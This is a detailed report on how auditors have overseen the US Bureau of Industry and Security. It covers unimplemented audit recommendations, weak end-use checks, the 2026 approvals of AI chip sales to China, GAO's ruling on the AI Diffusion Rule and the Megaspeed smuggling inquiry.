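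An intruder could do serious harm with BIS's data. License applications contain details of companies' products, prices and customers, and enforcement records could reveal which Chinese buyers BIS suspects or plans to visit. An intruder who could change the records could remove a warning about a buyer. The threat is realistic, because hackers based in China breached Commerce Department email accounts in July 2023, including some at BIS.

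The simulation's result weakens the assurance that Commerce OIG's other audits can give, because their reliability tests would probably miss an entry that an intruder had changed to another plausible value. The simulation is not evidence that anyone has tampered with license data. Commerce OIG withheld the names of the three networks, so outsiders can't tell whether they include CUESS or IMS-R.

BIS accepted all 13 recommendations. In its May 15, 2025 reply, BIS said it had already acted on some, including stronger passwords, and planned to address the rest, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog*. Commerce OIG published the evaluation a month later, so the office had not yet tested whether the changes worked.

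### Plans for new systems

BIS requested $3.5 million for computer improvements in fiscal 2025, less than 2 percent of its fiscal 2024 budget. Congress held its funding flat that year. GAO reported that BIS was making small improvements as resources allowed.

In June 2026 Commerce OIG gave no cost or completion date for BIS's planned overhaul of IMS-R and its other systems. BIS's plans for IMS-R in the meantime are unclear. In March 2026 BIS had promised Commerce OIG that it would add programming to IMS-R to help supervisors confirm follow-up after bad results. IMS-R lacks automatic reminders, and the new programming apparently won't include them, since BIS has no plans to add them.

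BIS's latest budget request focuses on hiring. For fiscal 2027, BIS requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. It had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases. These employees would probably produce many more records, which would increase BIS's need for a system that can connect those records.

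Some members of Congress want to require an overhaul of BIS's computer systems. In August 2025 Representative Jason Crow introduced *H.R. 4920*, a bill to modernize them and give the agency better tools for combining data and tracing supply chains. In June 2026 Crow's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* proposed that BIS continue this work through fiscal 2030 and replace its main systems with a "unified environment."

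The amendment makes the work subject to appropriations, so BIS would still need Congress to fund it. A unified system could connect a license to its shipments and inspections with less retyping. BIS would also need regular delivery and inventory records from exporters and buyers to know how many chips each buyer still had.

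## Whether Commerce carried out the recommendations

Commerce agreed to all four recommendations GAO made in June 2025, but GAO still listed every one as open in April 2026. Commerce OIG counts its 2020 recommendations on end-use checks as carried out, yet its auditors found the same weaknesses in 2026. BIS also agreed to the only recommendation in the 2024 licensing audit, then paused work on it.

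### What "implemented" means

GAO keeps a recommendation open until the agency has met the recommendation's purpose or changed circumstances have made it irrelevant. GAO then closes it as "implemented" or "not implemented," so a closed recommendation was not necessarily carried out. An agency can meet the purpose without following the exact wording, as Commerce did with GAO's 2002 recommendation on chipmaking equipment.

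Commerce must tell Congress and GAO in writing what it has done or plans to do about a recommendation, but it can change those plans later, even if it agreed with GAO. Under a Commerce Department order on GAO audits, a recommendation counts as resolved once managers agree on what to do about it, which may be long before they do it.

Commerce OIG's recommendations involve more procedure, which the Commerce Department's *Audit and Evaluation Resolution and Follow-Up* (2022) sets out. The bureau must submit an action plan with a target date for each recommendation it accepts. Commerce OIG then sorts recommendations by how far they have got:

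- **Unresolved:** Commerce OIG has not approved an action plan, in some cases because the plan is not due yet.
- **Resolved but unimplemented:** The bureau has agreed and Commerce OIG has approved its plan, but the work is unfinished.
- **Implemented:** Commerce OIG accepts that the bureau has done the work.

BIS can therefore agree to a recommendation and still have it listed as unresolved.

The department is supposed to decide within six months of the report what it will do. If BIS and the auditors can't agree, the dispute goes to a council made up of the inspector general, the head of BIS and the Assistant Secretary for Administration. If the council can't settle it, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce decides, and can either tell BIS to act or take its side.

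After Commerce OIG approves a plan, the bureau reports its progress every quarter and may ask to change the plan. Commerce's bureaus made 22 such requests in the six months ending in March 2026, according to Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

Commerce OIG can recheck a recommendation it has marked as implemented and reopen it if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not do what its plan required. Because the test is whether BIS followed its plan, BIS could pass with a weak plan that does not fix the original problem.

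### Where each recommendation stands

The table uses Commerce OIG's lists of March 31, 2026, and GAO's public database as of April 2026. Commerce OIG published its two newest audits after those lists, so the last two rows show the positions BIS and the auditors took in the reports.

| Report | Subject | Recommendations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce OIG, March 2020 | Choosing end-use checks | 3 | Counted as implemented |
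| Commerce OIG, Jan. 2023 | BIS's law enforcement work | 7 | 6 counted as implemented, 1 unimplemented |
| Commerce OIG, Sept. 2024 | License approvals for China | 1 | Unresolved, on hold |
| Commerce OIG, June 2025 | Detecting cyberattacks | 13 | All unimplemented |
| GAO, June 2025 | Staffing and information sharing | 4 | All open |
| Commerce OIG, May 2026 | End-use checks related to Russia and Belarus | 6 | 4 agreed, 1 counted as implemented, 1 disputed |
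| Commerce OIG, June 2026 | Post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong | 2 | Both agreed |

The table shows the 2020 audit's recommendations as implemented because the audit isn't on either of Commerce OIG's lists of unfinished recommendations. Commerce OIG also counts every recommendation from before fiscal 2019 as implemented. That would include those from 1999 and 2006, although BIS rejected at least one of the 1999 recommendations at the time.

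#### GAO's four recommendations

Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing, information sharing and license conditions, then told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further. The law required Commerce to send Congress and GAO a full written account of its plans by December 23 of that year.

Commerce's statement could mean that BIS will not carry out the recommendations, or only that the department will not write to GAO about them again. BIS may also have made some of the changes, such as consulting departments about their conditions, without reporting them. But GAO needs evidence to close a recommendation. It said it still considered all four recommendations valid and would keep following up.

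#### The 2024 recommendation on chip technology

Commerce OIG wanted BIS to reduce the risk that foreign employees of American chip companies would pass controlled technology to China. BIS submitted an action plan on November 25, 2024. Commerce OIG met with BIS to discuss the plan on January 23, 2025, three days after the change of administration, and again in March. BIS then stopped work on it while assessing what the "America First" trade policy meant for its rules on deemed exports.

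The department's six-month limit for a decision expired on March 23, 2025, so the decision was a year overdue by the date of Commerce OIG's list. Commerce OIG did not mention referring the matter to the Deputy Secretary. A policy review could justify waiting if BIS might start requiring licenses for these employees, but it is a weaker reason for doing nothing in the meantime, because the auditors had asked BIS to manage the risk under the existing policy.

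#### The cybersecurity recommendations

BIS said in May 2025 that it had acted on some of the 13 recommendations on detecting intruders. Ten months later, Commerce OIG still listed all 13 as unimplemented. BIS may have finished some of the work without yet satisfying the auditors.

#### The 2026 recommendations

BIS had promised to write action plans for two audits. The plan for the Russia and Belarus audit was due on July 3, 2026, and the plan for the China audit was due on August 22. It is unclear whether BIS met either deadline. Commerce OIG's list for the six months ending September 30 is the first that could include either plan.

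BIS refused the May audit's recommendation to assess how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. Commerce OIG called the reply "nonresponsive" and asked BIS to reconsider. The six-month limit for settling the dispute passed on November 4.

The auditors counted the recommendation to study the cost of automated tools as implemented, so they have no further reason under it to check whether BIS ever gets the money for the tools. A related recommendation calls for BIS to introduce a systematic way of choosing shipments. BIS agreed, but promised only to review the tools it already had.

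### Repeated findings on end-use checks, 1999 to 2026

Commerce OIG has criticized BIS's management of end-use checks in four different years, but some of the findings are only superficially similar.

| Problem | 1999 | 2006 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits not made or not confirmed | Visit confirmed in only 61 of 90 checks by embassy staff | None of 5 verifications required by licenses for China | None reported | 23 of 642 verifications never made |
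| Results not recorded or not closed | 245 of 311 checks by BIS agents missing from the licensing system | None reported | Some checks open for years without a final rating | 76 checks not closed on time |
| Poor choice of checks | Congress required a check on every fast computer | Hong Kong checks on goods that could go to the mainland without a license | No common method | No common method |

BIS failed to close checks in both 2020 and 2026, although the failure moved one step earlier in the process. In 2020, checks stayed open because supervisors had not given them a final rating. Commerce OIG's June 2026 audit found that most stayed open because specialists had not sent the results to a supervisor. In both cases, BIS had no routine for noticing unfinished checks, and the deadlines it wrote after the earlier audit did not solve this.

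BIS also still lacked a common method for choosing shipments. After the 2020 audit, it agreed to write standard procedures for selecting and reviewing checks, but Commerce OIG found in May 2026 that it had produced only data-entry guides, which did not require specialists to record how they chose shipments. Commerce OIG made a new, much more detailed recommendation instead of reopening the old one. Its eight parts include documenting the analysis behind each choice and using risk assessments to test whether the targeting works.

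The missed visits of 2006 and 2026 probably reflect the same fault, since the auditors recommended better tracking both times, but the evidence is weaker here. The 2006 visits were a condition of the license, while BIS itself had approved the 2026 visits. Commerce OIG's public summary of the 2006 review also does not explain why the five visits never happened, and the Chinese government may have prevented some of them.

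The 1999 findings had different causes. Embassy commercial officers, who did not work for BIS, were responsible for the unconfirmed visits. The results were missing because agents' reports were not copied into the licensing system, an error that a supervisor tracking every open check would not necessarily have caught.

The 2006 finding on how Commerce chose its checks was about checking the wrong goods, while later findings on the subject were about inconsistent methods.

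There is good evidence that BIS failed to fix some faults for six years after promising to do so, but the evidence does not support the claim that it has ignored the same advice since 1999.

### Why the problems lasted

#### Money

BIS has often blamed a lack of money. It told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" was one reason for its short-term staffing plans, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). BIS also told Commerce OIG that the number of officers and the travel budget limited how many checks it could make.

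Limited funding is a good explanation for the old computer systems and the small number of visits, but not for many of the unfinished recommendations. Asking the Defense Department before deleting one of its conditions costs almost nothing, and tracking the China verifications would have cost little. Commerce OIG argued that having few staff makes it more necessary to choose checks systematically. It also noted that Congress had recently given BIS money specifically to hire more export control officers.

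BIS's budget request for fiscal 2027 is nearly double its previous budget, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*. The long-term workforce plan that GAO recommended would help Congress judge whether BIS needs the new positions in the request.

#### Management

Commerce OIG attributed the unfinished verifications in China and Hong Kong to insufficient oversight. The evidence for this is strong, because managers did not know about the backlog and BIS was able to correct individual cases once the auditors pointed them out.

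Under Secretary Kessler blamed the last administration, but the 2020 audit covered checks from fiscal years 2015 through 2017, so the weak supervision has lasted through several changes of leadership. Former officials told CBS News of "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Howard Lutnick. Those conditions can't explain the weak supervision either, because Lutnick became Commerce Secretary in 2025, after the audited period had ended. If the officials are right, though, the conditions could make it harder for BIS to carry out the new recommendations.

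A Senate subcommittee's majority staff concluded that BIS had not used all its enforcement authority and that Congress had not funded it adequately, according to Inside Trade's *Senate panel report*.

#### Changing priorities

The 2024 recommendation on chip technology is the best evidence that changing priorities matter, because BIS said it put the recommendation on hold due to a new trade policy. BIS also cited "evolving Administration priorities" when it refused to assess how many shipments it should check. The department's turn away from industry outreach, which Powers described, weakens the promise BIS made to the auditors in 2024.

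BIS had deadlines in writing for closing end-use checks, and it did not tell the auditors that any administration had suspended those deadlines. New priorities therefore do not explain why BIS left checks open.

#### Lack of compulsion

Neither auditor can punish BIS for ignoring a recommendation. Commerce's December 2025 reply to GAO shows how easily a department can stop cooperating after agreeing. Commerce OIG has a six-month limit and can appeal to the Deputy Secretary, but these did not produce a decision on the 2024 recommendation.

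Commerce usually implements its inspector general's recommendations eventually, at least officially. Of the 76 recommendations Commerce OIG made across the department in fiscal 2020, only three remained unimplemented in March 2026. Of the 104 it made in fiscal 2025, 67 remained unimplemented, which suggests that many recommendations take years. BIS may face few consequences for delay because nothing compels it to act, but most of Commerce's bureaus work under the same rules and finish most of what they agree to.

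Stronger requirements to comply might also have changed little after the 2020 audit, because BIS wrote the guides it had promised and Commerce OIG counted the recommendations as implemented. The auditors could have discovered sooner that the guides were inadequate by testing a few new end-use checks before closing the recommendations.

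## AI chip licenses approved since December 2025

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. No published audit covers these licenses, and there is no public sign that anyone has asked GAO or Commerce OIG for one. The January 2026 rule and the license records a House committee released in November show what an audit would have to test.

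### What the January 2026 rule requires

Under the rule, a chip's total processing performance (its peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations) must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples of chips within these limits. Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify for case-by-case review. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped from a third country, transfers within China, and sales to Chinese companies' sites abroad.

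Chips made abroad, such as the H200, must enter the United States before they are exported to China or Macau, and the importer pays a 25 percent duty on them, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Auditors can use the additional import records to compare the number of chips that came in with the number that went out.

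The exporter must also meet nine requirements.

| What the exporter certifies or supplies | Record or check that would test it |
|---|---|
| How many of the same chips it has shipped to U.S. customers, and the chip's specifications | Sales and delivery records; specifications of the chips already on the U.S. market |
| Exports will not delay U.S. orders for advanced chips or take factory capacity from U.S. customers | Promised and actual delivery dates; contracts with the chip factory |
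| China and Macau will get no more than half as much computing power from this chip as U.S. customers have | Export filings under all licenses, added up and compared with U.S. sales |
| No military, weapons or restricted party will use the chips, on site or remotely | Ownership records, BIS's background report on the buyer, other departments' advice |
| The buyer's "Know Your Customer" procedures for screening those who rent the chips | A sample of the buyer's customers, to see whether it screened them |
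| A list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places | The list, compared with the buyer's billing records |
| A cloud company will not pass AI models trained on the chips to undisclosed users, or let barred parties use them | The company's contracts and access logs |
| The physical security at the buyer's site | A visit |
| A qualified U.S. laboratory will review every shipment before export | The lab's certificate, matched to the shipment filing |

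Auditors could use records kept in the United States to check the supply requirements, the 50 percent cap and the lab reviews. The lab may test a representative sample of each batch, which seems reasonable for a mass-produced chip. The requirements on customers and remote access are much harder to check, because they depend on what a Chinese company does after delivery.

The 50 percent cap applies to cumulative sales, so auditors could not test it one license at a time. A company that has shipped 1 million chips of one model to American customers and none to China could send China 500,000. If it applied for three licenses of 300,000 chips each on the same day, each would be within the cap, but together they would exceed it by 400,000. The rule does not explain how to count chips that BIS has approved but the company has not shipped. For all 879,868 approved chips to fit under the cap, Nvidia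 and AMD would need to have shipped about 1.76 million of the two models to American customers.

The list of remote users can become outdated. The exporter names the intended users when it applies, and the rule does not require it to update the list, though BIS could add that requirement as a license condition. A cloud company in Shanghai could sign up a new customer the day after delivery, and the list in BIS's file would still look complete. GAO and Commerce OIG have no obvious way to get customer records from a company in China, but they could ask BIS whether it had ever seen those records.

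In the rule, BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using any methods it considers appropriate. Auditors could hold BIS to this promise by asking what it confirmed for each license and how. The wording is loose enough for BIS to argue that few elements were relevant.

BIS also seems to have expected the rule to create little paperwork. It estimated that the rule would bring 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours to applicants' paperwork burden, or about 17 minutes per application. That is hardly enough time to describe a foreign customer's screening procedures, let alone gather data on factory capacity.

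### The license records

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the Export Control Reform Act to release BIS's records on applications to sell these chips to China. BIS normally keeps license applications confidential. Its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that it gives them to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee on request. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes Mast's release as the most detailed disclosure in the act's history.

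J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) quotes the totals from a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also reports the figures for the four named buyers.

| | Chips | Share of approved chips |
|---|---|---|
| Companies applied to sell | 3,444,160 | |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | 100% |
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
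| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | under 1% |
| Other buyers | about 608,000 | 69% |

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell. Some applications for the rest may have been pending or returned rather than refused.

Nvidia filed one of the largest applications, for 445,000 H200s for Tencent alone, on December 19, 2025, almost four weeks before the January rule took effect. For applications filed before then, auditors would need to find out whether BIS later asked the exporter for the nine certifications. An approved file might also lawfully lack some of them, because the exporter can promise to submit them before it ships.

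#### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

All four named buyers are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Auditors would therefore have to compare each buyer's license date with its listing date.

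An exporter's certification would not be false merely because the buyer is on the Pentagon's list, since the certification relies on the export regulations' definitions of a military user and does not mention the list. But the listings make it more important to know what the Defense Department recommended on these applications, and USXPORTS should contain those recommendations.

#### Intermediaries and empty offices

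The committee described three firms that appeared on several of Nvidia's applications, Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres Systems, as possible smuggling fronts. It relied on public reports, which are a reason to investigate but do not prove that any of the three diverted chips.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on December 2 that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix to facilitate H200 sales. When staff raised the smuggling reports, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, according to the Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). It matters under the January rule, because BIS presumes denial for transfers of these chips within China. A buyer BIS approved, such as a shopping website, could transfer the chips to a weapons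 laboratory.

Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, accused Commerce of a "profound lack of due diligence" in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They cited New York Times reporting that some approved buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses.

Repeating Commerce OIG's 2024 licensing audit might not reveal this problem, because an empty office with a party code would have passed that audit. A new audit would need independent evidence of who occupies the building.

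#### Commerce's response

Commerce said its approach to H200 licensing follows the January rule, which imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. That description of the rule is fair, but it does not show whether the applicants met the requirements or whether BIS checked.

### What the approvals cannot show

BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped," so the 879,868 chips are the most that exporters could have sent under them. The number that arrived in China was probably far lower. Reuters reported in May that BIS had cleared around 10 Chinese firms to buy H200s but that no deliveries had taken place (Shepardson and Freifeld, July). At a hearing on July 14, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few." Legis1 called this the first official confirmation of shipments.

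Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licenses. Neither Nvidia nor BIS has published a count of deliveries, and BIS's May summary does not cover licenses it approved later.

The approvals also don't show where the chips are now, who is renting them, or whether BIS has inspected the buyers' sites. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said Teter knew of no checks on H200s after they were shipped to China. This is weak evidence that no checks happened, since BIS could have visited a buyer without Teter's knowledge. There may also have been little to inspect, since there were so few deliveries.

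Because the approvals cover only 21 applications, auditors could read every file instead of drawing a sample, and compare each license with the exporter's certifications and the other departments' advice. They would find it harder to assess diversion until exporters ship more chips.

#### Who edited the license conditions

Auditors would also need to look at how BIS wrote the conditions on these licenses. According to the House majority's summary, Kessler sent Teter a draft of the national security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter shared it with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with several U.S. agencies.

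The committee's heading, that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, goes further than its evidence, because the summary does not identify any edit that BIS accepted. BIS often asks companies whether a requirement is workable, and a condition that no buyer can meet would be pointless. But these buyers had an interest in weaker conditions.

Auditors could settle the matter by comparing the draft, the companies' edits and the final licenses. They should also check whether BIS again removed conditions without consulting the other departments.

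### GAO's decision on the AI Diffusion Rule

GAO has ruled on one of Commerce's recent chip decisions, but only on a legal question. In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips and the model weights (the numerical parameters) of the most advanced AI models. Companies had to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

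Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether this announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it using special procedures.

On May 12, 2026, GAO issued *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), legal decision B-337935, which found that the refusal to enforce the rule, as stated in the press release, was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The planned rescission, also in the press release, was not yet reviewable because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule.

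Commerce had argued that the press release was only a first step and merely explained how it would use its enforcement discretion. The department relied on a court test for when an agency's action is final enough to sue over. GAO replied that the test concerns lawsuits, not congressional oversight, and that the instruction to staff was not provisional.

Commerce's better argument relied on an exception for internal agency procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce had not rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, so it could say that companies' legal duties had not changed. It cited a 2018 decision in which GAO treated the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal border crossings as internal procedure.

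GAO distinguished the two cases because prosecutors in 2018 had changed their priorities under a law that still applied, whereas Commerce had stopped applying an entire rule to anyone. As a result, companies no longer needed the licenses in practice. Commerce had also weakened its argument by telling GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

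#### How this differs from an audit

GAO's lawyers based the decision on the press release, the relevant statutes, earlier decisions and a letter explaining Commerce's legal views. They did not examine license files or trace shipments. The decision contains no recommendations for GAO to follow up. GAO also took no position on whether the AI Diffusion Rule was good policy or whether any chips reached China because Commerce stopped enforcing it.

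An audit could help with that last question. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, argues that the announcement left companies unsure whether they needed a license to sell chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad. On May 31, 2026, Commerce issued guidance that they did need one, but the guidance let buyers keep using the chips they already had.

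FDD infers from this guidance that American companies had been making such sales without licenses. This is plausible, but FDD acknowledges that the number of chips sold is unclear. Auditors could estimate it by matching a year of export filings to the buyers' parent companies, unless the buyers' ownership was hidden.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed case concerns possible chip smuggling through Southeast Asia, not the H200 licenses. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center operator, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a November letter from Senators Warren and Chris Coons published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In 2024, BIS began investigating whether the company was diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, and the government has not announced any charges.

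According to Commerce, its investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June they inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean authorities and interviewed Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia contacted the investigators directly in August and told them Kessler had said it could (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book."

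Later in 2025, Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request and the case moved there, according to unnamed sources cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Commerce's investigators had declined Nvidia's request for a meeting, and Kessler told them to follow the rules. If this account is right, the Justice Department's request is a more ordinary explanation for the pause than pressure from Nvidia. The best evidence would be the investigators' emails and the Justice Department's request, but neither is public.

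### Hearings and possible audits

Congress took up these matters after reports in the fall of 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom U.S. officials suspect of spying for China. China denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang and Alice Huang are not related.

House committees questioned Jensen Huang for about 11 hours on December 1. Meeks said Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). EconoTimes described the admission more narrowly, saying the diverted chips were not necessarily Nvidia's. According to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026), the committees have since released the 253-page interview record, in which they counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know."

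The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on December 3, and its chairman, Tim Scott, has called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify on December 10. Scott has also asked Commerce for a list of its "is informed" letters, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed.

In their letters to Commerce, Warren and Coons asked the department to preserve records and provide a briefing, Wyden and Neal asked only that it preserve records, and Meeks asked for answers and documents. These requests are not audits, and as of December 5, 2026, no request to GAO or Commerce OIG to review the H200 licenses or the Megaspeed case had become public. One may exist, since lawmakers do not always announce such requests. Warren, Wyden, Neal, Meeks, Scott and Mast each lead a committee or its minority, so GAO would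 give priority to a request from any of them.

No audit mandate appears in public reporting on the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill either, though a bill of that size could still contain one. A proposed amendment to the Senate version would require security mechanisms to detect diverted chips and would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern, according to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

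Senators asked GAO about the chip rules in January 2024, and GAO took about ten months to answer. At that pace, a request made this month would not produce a report until the fall of 2027.
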